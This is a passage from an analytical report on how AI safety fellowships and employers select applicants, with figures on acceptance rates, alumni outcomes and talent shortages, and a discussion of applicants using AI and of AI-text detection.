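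MATS selected on several qualities at once, so this problem almost certainly affects its data. The samples are also small. With 71 fellows, an observed correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.25, which would make the test modestly useful. Selectors have enough evidence to stop using small differences in coding scores to choose between strong applicants, but not enough to conclude that they could safely admit people who can't code.

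MATS has since changed its test, but it still tests applicants. For the January 2027 programme, it tells empirical applicants who reach the coding assessment to expect it to take three to five hours. Everyone also takes a 20-minute reasoning test.

#### Everything else on the application

Other application features predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better than the coding test did. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines them in a regression, which weights each feature to match the ratings as closely as possible. The features included education and, in rounds 8 and 9, reviewers' marks for qualities such as independence and publication record. Together they explained 8% of the variation in ratings in round 7, 34% in round 8 and 26% in round 9.

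The analysis summarises this as less than 25%, but two of its three figures are higher. The 34% may be too high, though, because a regression with many features and only 67 fellows will fit some of their ratings by chance. If it used nine features, as the description suggests, the usual statistical correction would reduce 34% to about 23%, and 26% to about 12%. "About a quarter at best" is therefore a fair summary of the corrected results but not of the published ones.

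The remaining three-quarters may have causes other than luck. A fellow may do badly because the project was a dead end or the mentor was too busy, and some mentors rate more generously than others. The ratings are also rather crude. Mentors marked several qualities separately, but a fellow who got a high mark for one usually got high marks for all of them, which suggests that mentors were often recording a general impression.

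#### Research taste and longer tests

In 2026 many streams also asked applicants to take a test of research taste (judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing). Applicants read about an imaginary research problem and assessed possible directions. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took the test, and it predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.634, about the same as the main score's 0.624 for the same people.

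The two measures were almost unrelated, so using both should be better than using either alone. Together they reached 0.669, but MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* acknowledges that the improvement is small enough to be due to chance. The grades were more useful at the extremes. Mentors ranked 47% of people who exceeded expectations and 12% of those who fell below them. Still, agreement with mentors' choices can't show that people with good marks for taste went on to do better research.

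A longer test gave a less encouraging result for the main score. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one large stream and designed their own five-hour engineering task for it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of only 0.05 between the main score and task results among the 87 people who completed the task. The main score had helped to select these people, so here too most of those with the lowest scores were already out. The six people who received offers had averaged 32 on the task, compared with 22 for those rejected, so task performance seems to have mattered a great deal.

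Neel Nanda, who mentors research on how AI models work internally, used an even longer trial. MATS (2025) announced that about 32 people would join his five-week online programme and about eight would continue to the summer fellowship. Of his trainees who also went through MATS's main process, 14 failed its second stage. Mentors still ranked eight of those 14, almost exactly the same proportion as among the nine who passed. Nanda may have ranked some of these people himself, so this is not an independent check. But five weeks of someone's work gave him much more evidence than an application form.

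#### Should applicants apply to many streams?

MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* finds that mentors ranked 5.5% of those who applied to one or two streams and 27% of those who applied to 11 to 15. It attributes most of the difference to strong applicants applying more widely.

Its own figures don't fully support that. People who applied to three to five streams had almost the same average score as those who applied to one or two, yet mentors ranked 19% of them, more than three times the share for the other group. The number of streams also had more weight than the score in a model that included both. The comparison is rough because the score is a poor measure of people on the policy and theory tracks, but applying to only one or two streams seems risky.

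Applying to many streams takes time because each requires its own answers. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an account of the next round, describes an applicant who spent 20–25 hours writing to nine streams. Eight rejected the applicant, and the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer. The applicant had done poorly on the coding test and thought the essay had secured the interview. The account recommends applying to three to five streams and writing better answers.

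### Other selection rounds

For one of its summer rounds (its published account does not give the year), ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, since some applied to work on more than one risk. Staff interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 31, or 5% of applications.

ERA relied on people to judge answers. Staff gave little weight to CVs and asked open-ended questions about applicants' motivation, reasoning and knowledge of the risk. Interviewers asked every candidate for a given subject the same questions. The application counted for five-eighths of the final score and the interview for three-eighths. ERA found that interviews changed the order of candidates considerably, though it hasn't published any evidence on whether the new order was better.

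ERA had planned for about 20 fellows but added remote places after seeing so many good applications. It also turned down some applicants because it thought they were overqualified.

ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, but 17 successful applicants reported an average of 6.8 hours, and one reported 20. ERA called the two-hour limit a mistake. If all applicants had averaged 6.8 hours, they would have spent nearly 4,300 hours in total, or about 138 for each place. Unsuccessful applicants may have spent less time, so the true figure could be much lower.

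ERA also found that because one person usually marked all of an applicant's answers, a good first answer could make the later ones look better. Staff decided that in future one person should mark everyone's first answer, another should mark everyone's second, and so on.

#### A hiring round for permanent jobs

Few employers publish this much about ordinary jobs, but Mieux Donner does. It is a French organisation that raises money for charities it considers highly effective. It doesn't specialise in existential risk, but it grew out of effective altruism and uses similar hiring methods. In 2026 it received 424 applications for four advertised roles. It planned to hire two people and hired three, one of them part-time.

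Forty-five percent of applicants passed the written application. Only 27 of the 163 people who took the next stage, a set of practical tasks and tests, passed it. After a working session and a final interview, four met the standard. The organisation spent about 160 hours on the round, including 100 on assessing candidates.

Mieux Donner reports that written applications barely predicted performance on the tasks, and recommends giving candidates a realistic work test early. The advice is sensible, but the evidence has the same limitation as MATS's, since people with weak written applications never attempted the tasks. The new employees also had not worked there long enough to show whether those who did well on the tasks did well in the job.

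Mieux Donner meant the practical tasks to count for two-thirds of the second-stage score, and tests of personality and problem-solving for one-third. But test results varied much more between candidates, so the tests affected the ranking more than their weight suggested. To give them one-third of the influence, Mieux Donner would have had to reduce their weight to a quarter. MATS's 50-35-15 formula could have the same problem. If nearly everyone got a similar mark for soft skills, that part would hardly affect the ranking.

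### Acceptance rates and repeated applications

Some people in the field quote acceptance rates below 3%. The best support comes from Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time. Pivotal estimates that similar programmes accept 1–5% of applicants and that it accepts around 3%. It doesn't name the programmes or give applicant numbers, but its estimate of its own rate should be reliable.

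Published acceptance rates vary widely, partly because the programmes differ. SPAR, which accepts many more people, offers part-time research projects that fellows can do remotely. Its rate comes from an applicant, yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*.

| Programme or employer | Applicants | Accepted or hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mieux Donner, 2026 | 424 | 3 | 0.7% |
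| Pivotal, typical round | – | About 25 | About 3% |
| ERA, one summer | 556 | 31 | 5.6% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| SPAR, one round | – | – | About 18% |

An acceptance rate below 3% is therefore realistic for some fellowships and for ordinary jobs, but MATS and ERA, the two fellowships with the fullest figures, accepted applicants at roughly twice that rate. Rates also varied within MATS, where only six (2.2%) of the 277 people who chose the computing infrastructure track received an offer, although some of them had also chosen other tracks.

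If someone applied to ten programmes with a 3% chance of success at each, and the results were independent, they would have about a 26% chance of at least one offer. The chance of ten rejections would be 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

But the same person is applying each time, with the same CV and often the same referees. Suppose that one applicant in ten is strong and has a 21% chance at each programme, while the other nine have a 1% chance. The average is still 3%. After ten applications, a strong applicant has a 91% chance of at least one offer and each of the others has about 10%. Across the whole group the chance is 18%, compared with 26% if everyone had a 3% chance each time. An applicant who has been rejected nine times also probably has a lower chance at the tenth programme than the published rate.

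Constellation runs Astra and also manages applications for the Anthropic Fellows programme, and some MATS applicants were under consideration for Anthropic's fellowship at the same time. One opinion of an applicant's work could therefore affect several decisions. A rejection from one programme is a weaker sign of how another will decide when the two look for different things. Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship rejected the applicant who had applied to nine streams, but OpenAI's safety team later chose that person through MATS.

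MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counted 569 returning applicants in summer 2026, about 26% of the total. They did better than first-time applicants, mostly because a larger share of them got through the early stages. This doesn't prove that practice helped, since people who had come close the first time were probably more likely to try again.

Some rejections are mistakes. SPAR told one applicant, yeedrag, that they had been rejected from every project, but two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised to hear it. The mentors had misunderstood how the selection worked. Yeedrag contacted the organisers and got a place.

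Programmes have tried to reduce the time it takes to apply. One applicant, yeedrag, spent 22 hours on an application to MATS and did not receive an offer. MATS later shortened its first form and expected most people to finish it in one or two hours (MATS, 2026). Pivotal now aims for less than an hour, plus 15–30 minutes for each mentor. Shorter forms mainly help people who are rejected at the first stage, because the later tests and interviews still take a long time. They may also attract more applicants and so lower the acceptance rate.

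### Applicants' use of AI

MATS does not allow applicants to use language models to write any part of an application unless the instructions for a particular form or test permit it. It checks for AI-written text and may disqualify people who break the rule. MATS itself used language models to screen and mark applications in 2026.

The rule would be hard to enforce strictly. MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text is AI-written. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. It flagged about half the answers to technical governance questions.

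These flags do not prove cheating, because Pangram can make mistakes and people who write in a second language may have used AI only to correct their English. Applicants who submitted several answers also had more chances of being flagged by mistake. If MATS had rejected everyone with a flag, it would have lost more than a third of these applicants, including some who had followed the rule.

Applicants did worse on average if Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged their writing. Almost all applicants answered a question about how they would reduce the risks from AI. Mentors ranked 5.1% of those whose answers Pangram strongly attributed to AI, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers it attributed to people. It is unclear from the analysis whether selectors marked down AI-written text or weaker applicants relied on AI more.

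Mieux Donner took a different approach and judged the quality of answers whether or not AI had helped. Staff put their questions to leading models before the round began and set the marks so that a typical ChatGPT answer would get about 5 out of 10. Candidates who used AI well could still do better than that. Those who copied from it lost marks in proportion to how obvious it was:

- Seven people pasted in an AI answer without adding anything. None passed the first stage.
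- Sixteen people followed the structure of an AI answer closely. Two passed.
- Forty-three people left in at least one awkward, artificial phrase. Sixteen passed, or 37%, not far below the 45% for all applicants.

This method rewards the ability to improve on what a model produces, which is useful in most office jobs. But it works only while people can beat the models. Mieux Donner found that new models had mastered some of its questions between rounds, and expects it to become harder to find half-hour tasks that a talented person can do and AI can't.

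In 2026, MATS staff labelled 24 people as having cheated with AI on its research-taste test. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 for applicants given the highest grade, so staff could not tell the two groups apart by score. Mentors still ranked three of the 24.

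## Surveys of people who got in: their backgrounds, routes and later jobs

Admission records end when a programme makes its offers. Surveys and alumni records cover more of a career, from how people first heard about existential risk to the jobs they took after a fellowship.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited 242 people who worked on the long-term future, or were considering it, to explain how they had got there. It received 217 replies, or about 90%, which is high for a form that probably took three hours. A $200 payment may have raised the response rate.

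Staff found the 242 by asking well-connected advisers in areas such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people with especially promising careers, preferably people the advisers had become aware of since 2017. The sample was therefore not random, and someone who did good work in a government laboratory but knew none of the advisers had little chance of an invitation.

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were studying for one, and that 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Sixty-one percent had attended one of the world's 15 top-ranked universities. The figure for undergraduate degrees alone was 44%, compared with about 15% in a 2019 survey of effective altruists in general. Graduates of these universities may do unusually well in the field, or the advisers may have known more of them, and the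 survey can't separate the two explanations.

Half the respondents had come across effective altruism or related ideas by age 20. Open Philanthropy found that another person played some part in 36% of these first encounters, for example by recommending something to read. No individual had introduced more than two respondents. About 4% first met the ideas in a class, nearly always a philosophy class.

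Respondents also named up to four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. According to Open Philanthropy, only about half of the 867 answers had a clear connection with effective altruism or related ideas. The others included personal advantages such as a supportive family. Among the answers that named something specific, Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* gives roughly 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to individuals, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and online forums. University groups mattered much more than other local groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half of all the credit given to groups.

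Advisers weighted each respondent's answers by how valuable they expected that person's career to be, which changed some rankings. OpenAI did much better in the weighted results because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their own employer. Respondents also knew that staff at a major funder could see who had written each answer, which may have discouraged criticism of the funder and its grantees.

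Rose acknowledges that the data come mainly from success stories. This causes survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from studying only the people who made it through. Suppose one university group has 100 members, another has 1,000, and ten people from each go on to work on existential risk. In a survey of those 20 people, the groups would appear equally effective, even though members of the smaller group were ten times as likely to enter the field. The survey would also miss anyone a group had put off.

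### The routes people named in 2023

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a 2026 article by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives some of the results. The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies and nonprofits, and promising people early in their careers. They listed the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list of options. The table shows the most common specific answers, with MATS included for comparison.

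| Influence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Writing by Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom or Toby Ord | 4% each |
| MATS | 2% |

We can't compare these figures directly with those from 2020, because Open Philanthropy mostly reported the 2020 results as shares of answers instead of shares of people. In 2023, for example, 82 of the 329 respondents, or 25%, mentioned university groups. If each respondent gave four answers, those 82 mentions would be 6% of all answers.

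The article reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that its author's team was funding, and cites this as a reason for more work of that kind. The result is more convincing because the question was open, so respondents were not prompted to mention a grantee. But the funder again chose whom to survey, and its staff are more likely to know people who came through programmes it funds. The article also gives no response rate.

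The 2% figure for MATS is a poor guide to its importance today, because the programme was less than two years old in 2023 and many respondents had chosen their careers before it existed.

A list of influences also doesn't show how one step leads to another. In Multiplier's account, someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety, began research with a grant in 2022, paused his doctorate to join MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. He could reasonably credit the book, the grant or the fellowship. Ryan Kidd did a physics doctorate in Australia, where he helped to run a university group. The Future of Humanity Institute turned him down before he joined the pilot of MATS, which he now helps to lead.

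### The wider movement and newer surveys

The most recent survey of the whole effective altruism movement, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. It has no response rate because nobody knows how many effective altruists there are. About 69% of respondents were men and 75% were white. Their median age was 31, and they had typically become involved at 24, some years older than Open Philanthropy's respondents were when they first heard of the ideas.

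Career advice and personal contacts were the most common routes into the movement. Some 59% of respondents said that 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, 45% said the same of personal contacts and 31% of a local or university group. 80,000 Hours had sent many of its own readers to the survey, but excluding them lowered its figure to 53%, so they explain only a small part of the result.

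However, these people are not a good sample of existential risk researchers. Only 29% said their main way of doing good was working full-time on an important cause, and for many of them the cause would have been global poverty or animal welfare. The movement does not seem to have run a survey in 2025. A reader of Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which is based on the 2024 results, asked why there wasn't one.

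Newer surveys of AI specialists have covered other subjects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts' views of the risks. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Evidently, people can work in AI without encountering the basic ideas of AI safety. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, covers what employers need, not how their staff got in. No comparable survey of biosecurity researchers seems to exist, so the routes described here may be much less typical of epidemiologists and virologists.

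### What MATS alumni do next

MATS has published more about its alumni than most fellowships have. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and it reports that 72 of them (46%) replied. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40% and a doctorate for 20%. The proportion with doctorates was low for a research programme, though some of the others were still studying for one.

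Of the 72, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Independent research can be a productive career or a way to stay active between short grants. One former fellow had been applying for suitable AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

#### How much could the missing replies matter?

More than half of the alumni did not reply, which creates a self-selection problem. Someone with a new job at Anthropic may be more willing to fill in a form about career progress than someone who has gone back to selling software.

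We can work out how far this could change the result. If 72 people were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni. About 56 of the 72 were doing alignment work, and 85 people did not reply. Let *q* be the share of those 85 who were also in the field. The true share for all alumni was then:

True share = 0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × *q*

If none of the missing 85 worked in the field, the true share was 56 of 157, or about 36%. If all of them did, it was 141 of 157, or about 90%. Neither extreme is likely. If half of them did, the share would be about 63%.

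If we count only jobs and internships, which excludes independent researchers, the range falls to between about 23% and 77%. Both calculations assume that people described their work accurately, so the real uncertainty is slightly greater.

When asked about the survey, a MATS staff member wrote that the data were incomplete and that MATS was looking up where each former fellow worked. That would be a much better method, since most people's employers are easy to find online.

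#### The later claim of 80%

In a 2026 recruitment notice, MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the field. MATS gives the same percentages in an earlier recruitment post and says that more than 200 alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and RAND.

These figures may come from the search that MATS described, in which case non-response would matter much less. But neither notice explains the method, the definition of safety work or how MATS counted people it could not find. If 80% were also correct for the first four programmes, people who did not answer the 2024 survey would have been about as likely to work in the field as those who did. That is possible, particularly as they have had more time to find jobs.

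Of the 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension after one of MATS's 2024 programmes, 61% were working full-time on AI safety about five months later and another 22% were doing some related work, according to MATS. A third of the group were independent researchers. Some people evidently need longer than five months to find a stable job, even after extra funding and mentoring.

A job at a leading AI company is not necessarily a safety job. One of the 72 respondents in 2024 said they worked on making AI more capable. MATS also mentioned two alumni who answered too late to be counted, one of whom was on the Anthropic team that does the main training of new models.

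#### What helped them

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. In its analysis, MATS does not say how many people it asked, and it warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The tables cover 106 of the respondents.

Alumni could name several ways the programme had helped them. Better research or technical skills received 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24 and a reference from a mentor 21. The written summary puts connections and a stronger CV at the top and says that people named skills less often. This is wrong for the individual answers, since skills received the most mentions. It is more defensible if the CV, connections and references are combined, which gives 75 mentions, though the same person may have mentioned all three.

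Skills also ranked first in the 2024 survey. When asked how MATS had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% of alumni mentioned skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could easily recognise. When they rated parts of the programme, more placed a high value on the other fellows (82%) than on mentors (72%).

The employment figures from 2025 are harder to believe. Taken together, the rows of the table put about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, which is possible only if most respondents were counted in both categories. The summary gives "50–80%+" for AI safety organisations. The categories probably overlap or contain errors, so these numbers add little to the 80% that MATS advertises.

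### Figures from other programmes

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, tracked everyone it accepted for its 2022 AI alignment course. *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Staff judged that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. About two years later, they searched for each person online, sent out a survey and concluded that 123 (about 36%, although BlueDot gives 37%) were working on it more or less full-time.

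This method is better than counting only survey replies, because people who ignored the survey stay in the total. It could still miss people with no public profile. BlueDot's staff also decided which jobs counted, and they had reason to want a high number. The 123 people would be more than a tenth of everyone McAleese counted in AI safety in 2025, which suggests either that the course was remarkably important or that BlueDot defined the field more broadly than McAleese did.

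Of the 105 people who had entered the field since BlueDot Impact's course began, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to. BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and staff believe that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course cost roughly £440 a student, or about £7,500 for each of the 20. This figure is uncertain because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 might have changed some of their minds anyway.

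In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at the profiles of more than 600 fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay calls the result preliminary, and it rests on quick personal judgements about what counted as safety work. The profiles also included people who were still on a fellowship. About 11% of all the fellows, and 20% of ERA's, went on to another fellowship, so staying in the field does not always mean having found a job.

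Other programmes publish headline figures with less explanation. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit of 17 programmes, found that Talos, which trains people for AI policy, gave a figure of 70% in an appeal for donations. LASR Labs, a London research programme, gave 90% in recruitment posts.

| Group | People covered | Share working in the field | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
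| MATS, first four programmes | 72 of about 157 | 78% | Survey |
| MATS, 2024 extension | 36 | 61% full-time | Interviews and surveys |
| MATS, all alumni before 2025 | Not stated | 80% | Not stated |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 342 | 36% | Online search and survey |
| Nine fellowships | More than 600 | About 80% | Online profiles |
| Talos | 83 | 70% | Not stated |
| LASR Labs | Not stated | 90% | Not stated |

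BlueDot accepted 76% of applicants for a part-time course, whereas MATS is far more selective. Strong applicants may do well whatever a programme teaches them, so the table does not show that MATS is twice as effective as BlueDot.

### Would they have got in anyway?

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If 80% of fellows enter the field but 70% would have done so anyway, the programme raised the share by ten percentage points. It may also have helped the 70% start sooner or do better work, but a count of jobs doesn't measure that.

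Most programmes ask their alumni whether the programme made a difference. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could apply to almost any publication. Some alumni were more definite, and one told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Apollo's co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, was already doing AI safety research before he joined MATS, so its main effect on his career may have been to help him found an organisation rather than enter the field.

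MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found another way into the field. That is a reasonable concern, but even they might have failed to get a job without an experienced mentor or a good reference.

#### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a better comparison. They wanted the same career and their applications were almost as strong, so their later jobs give a reasonable idea of what fellows would have done without the programme.

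The usual method is a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below a cut-off score. Researchers plot each applicant's score against a later outcome, such as whether they were working on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Stronger applicants will probably do better, so success should rise gradually with the score. If it also jumps at the cut-off, the programme is the likely cause, because applicants just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise very similar.

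MATS's summer 2026 round would not fit this design perfectly, since mentors ranked the finalists and no single score decided the offers, but MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. If 75% of the fellows and 60% of those on the waiting list later worked in the field, the programme's apparent effect would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Combining three rounds of this size would reduce the margin to about eight points. The comparison would still slightly overstate MATS's effect, because mentors preferred the people who got offers.

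Some people on the waiting list would join other fellowships. In Clay's data, 21.5% of fellows had done more than one. The comparison would therefore measure how much MATS adds over an applicant's next-best option, which may be less than it would add if no other programme existed. This is still useful to a funder choosing between programmes.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters found none at any of the 17 programmes, even though the programmes reject most applicants and have their contact details. Only two programmes published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Many are too small to run a reliable study alone, so the audit recommends combining their data. Applicants would need to consent or have their privacy protected another way, because they supplied the information only to apply.

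Kidd, of MATS, replied to the audit that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety as quickly as possible, even if some of them would have entered the field anyway. Kidd also wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had not published the investigations. Outsiders therefore cannot check how thorough they were.

Another commenter suggested choosing at random among the best applicants, which would give much stronger evidence. Kidd objected that this could mean admitting slightly weaker fellows when every round matters. That objection to random selection has some merit, but it doesn't apply to looking up what happened to people MATS has already turned down.

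Even a good comparison of applicants would not show whom employers would have hired otherwise. If a former fellow gets a job at METR that an equally good candidate would have taken, the programme has changed who works there without adding to METR's research. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to ask employers about their next-best candidates. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that had come close to doing this, 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

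## Interviews with employers and applicants: whether the field is short of people

Many employers in AI safety call the field talent-constrained, meaning a lack of suitable people holds it back more than a lack of money, but their vacancies attract hundreds of applicants. Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), a jobseeker's complaint that drew replies from several employers, describes about 25 applications to organisations linked to effective altruism, all for posts with hundreds of candidates. One post, at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had more than 1,200.

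Employers can struggle to fill posts despite having many applicants if few of them can do the job, or if employers are bad at recognising those who can. Interviews are the best available evidence on this because employers can explain why they left a post empty. But both groups can easily slant their answers, since employers want more applicants and applicants want an easier hiring process.

### The 2026 review

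In late April 2026 Zurek, who also analysed the 80,000 Hours job board, collected everything she could find on hiring in AI safety from about the past three years. Her *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) combines this material with five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals and some informal conversations. The table shows which of this evidence readers can look up and which they have to take on trust.

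| Role | Who is reported to be scarce | Published evidence | Unpublished or anecdotal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Senior people who can supervise others; research managers; security specialists | Two sets of employer interviews; a 2023 survey; job-board data | Zurek's own research on fellowships |
| Policy staff | People with technical and policy knowledge; experienced political operators | Mainly one 2023 article on hiring needs | Newer data on which skills employers want |
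| Generalists | Heads of operations, chiefs of staff, field-builders | Several forum posts from April 2026 | The five interviews; stories of unsuitable applicants |
| Grantmakers | People to assess proposals | Grantmakers' own articles | A conversation with one grantmaker |
| Leaders and founders | Possibly managers who also know operations, strategy or policy | A 2024 survey about effective altruism as a whole | Stories of long searches for a leader |

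The evidence is strongest for researchers and much weaker for the roles further down the table. Zurek says she found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and that no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) has reported one. She thinks the field probably does need more leaders, but she bases this on intuition. She had been around AI safety for only four months, and she warns that much of her material came from a few prolific organisations, particularly MATS and Coefficient Giving.

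By her figures, 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. The organisers of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists (people hired for operations, programme management or field-building), give the same range for research fellowships in general, so her figure may include some policy fellows. Anyone who completes two fellowships in a year may be counted twice. But even if the true number were 1,000, hiring them all would more than double the technical workforce of 2025.

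Zurek found 15 to 20 policy fellowships and guesses that they produce several hundred graduates a year. At least a few of the fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, which might mean that too few applicants met the standard. This comes from her unpublished research. The Existential Risk Alliance, by contrast, received so many good applications that it added places.

The shortage of grantmakers is easier to believe because the group is so small. Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Funders disagree with career advisers about who could become a grantmaker. 80,000 Hours suggests becoming an expert in a field first, but Julian Hazell, formerly of Coefficient Giving, took a grantmaking job there soon after finishing graduate school. Another grantmaker, who had also started young, told Zurek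 that employers often have to choose between an inexperienced person who shares their aims and an experienced outsider who may not, and that the inexperienced person is usually the better hire.

### What employers told interviewers

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They reported plenty of able junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Mentoring gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many people, so employers look for people who need almost no supervision.

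A bad hire sets a small team back, so managers want to hear from somebody who has worked with the candidate. They found academic references nearly useless because, as one said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave more weight to a recommendation from an AI safety researcher they trusted than to credentials, publications or an interview. This helps explain why fellowships matter so much in hiring, but several employers thought even three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work alone. Some instead wanted a shorter, four-week trial so that they could see four or five times as many people.

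The interviews also revealed vacancies that outsiders could not easily fill. AI companies tend to move their existing engineers into the jobs that turn safety research into working products, because those engineers already know the company's systems. A few large organisations had room for more staff but could not get permission to hire them.

MATS describes its findings as impressions, not statistics. It chose whom to interview, and spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical research. It also has an interest in showing that the field needs training programmes. But its main finding, that the field lacks senior people, is more credible because it doesn't obviously promote a programme that mostly trains junior ones.

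BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar findings. The hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks from AI. They would accept an excellent record in another field instead of years in AI safety. Their organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies, so part of what they call a talent shortage may be a shortage of money to pay experienced people. The article ends by recommending BlueDot's own course for getting started.

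### Are generalists scarcer than researchers?

The organisers of the Generator Residency argue that the field is short of generalists. In their experience, and that of organisations they know, an advertisement for a researcher often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. An advertisement for a generalist may attract hundreds of applications, but no more than five from people with the necessary competence, commitment and knowledge of the field. The organisers also count about seven training fellowships for people outside research, with some 300 places this year, compared with more than 20 fellowships for researchers.

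The comparison of training places is weaker evidence for the organisers' case than it appears. They estimate that a few hundred people do generalist work and a few thousand do research, which is perhaps one generalist job for every ten in research. There is about one generalist training place for every seven or eight in research, so the training is roughly in proportion to the jobs. The number of qualified applicants per vacancy is better evidence, but it is anecdotal, and the organisers published it in an article that invited people to apply to their programme.

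How hard generalists are to find depends largely on what they have to know. Zurek says organisations can usually fill finance and legal jobs from outside, but she thinks programme management and field-building require a deep understanding of AI safety. She wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside the community. When a reader questioned this, Zurek explained that such people exist but are hard to recruit because they have no common job title or meeting place. Another reader disagreed, arguing that the environmental movement has been organising people for over a century and that tens of thousands of people do similar work in labour, religious and health movements. If that reader is right, employers could reduce the shortage by searching more widely.

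Employers disagree about how long it takes to learn the subject. In another set of interviews from 2026, several said a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no experience of AI safety and was delighted with the result. When it came to research managers, however, one participant thought knowledge of the field was essential, and another thought seniority mattered more. The leader of a small research organisation did not consider hiring generalists a major problem, having filled the last difficult vacancy through a referral.

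### Mid-career professionals trying to get in

Those interviews were part of a project by two people who were trying to move into AI safety. They approached about 20 organisations and based their first article on seven interviews and a written reply. For the second, they did 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals who wanted to enter the field and seven with leaders or recruitment specialists. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy, technology and consulting said moving into AI safety was the most complicated career change they had ever made.

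At least three candidates had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours. Nine did not know which parts of their experience employers valued, and three organisations admitted that they found it hard to judge credentials from outside the field. Seven candidates no longer felt able to keep going, and five had started building something of their own instead.

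The employers in the project had problems too. One received 670 applications for one special projects job. Another found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Some applicants could not discuss the experience listed on their own CVs, presumably because AI had helped to write them.

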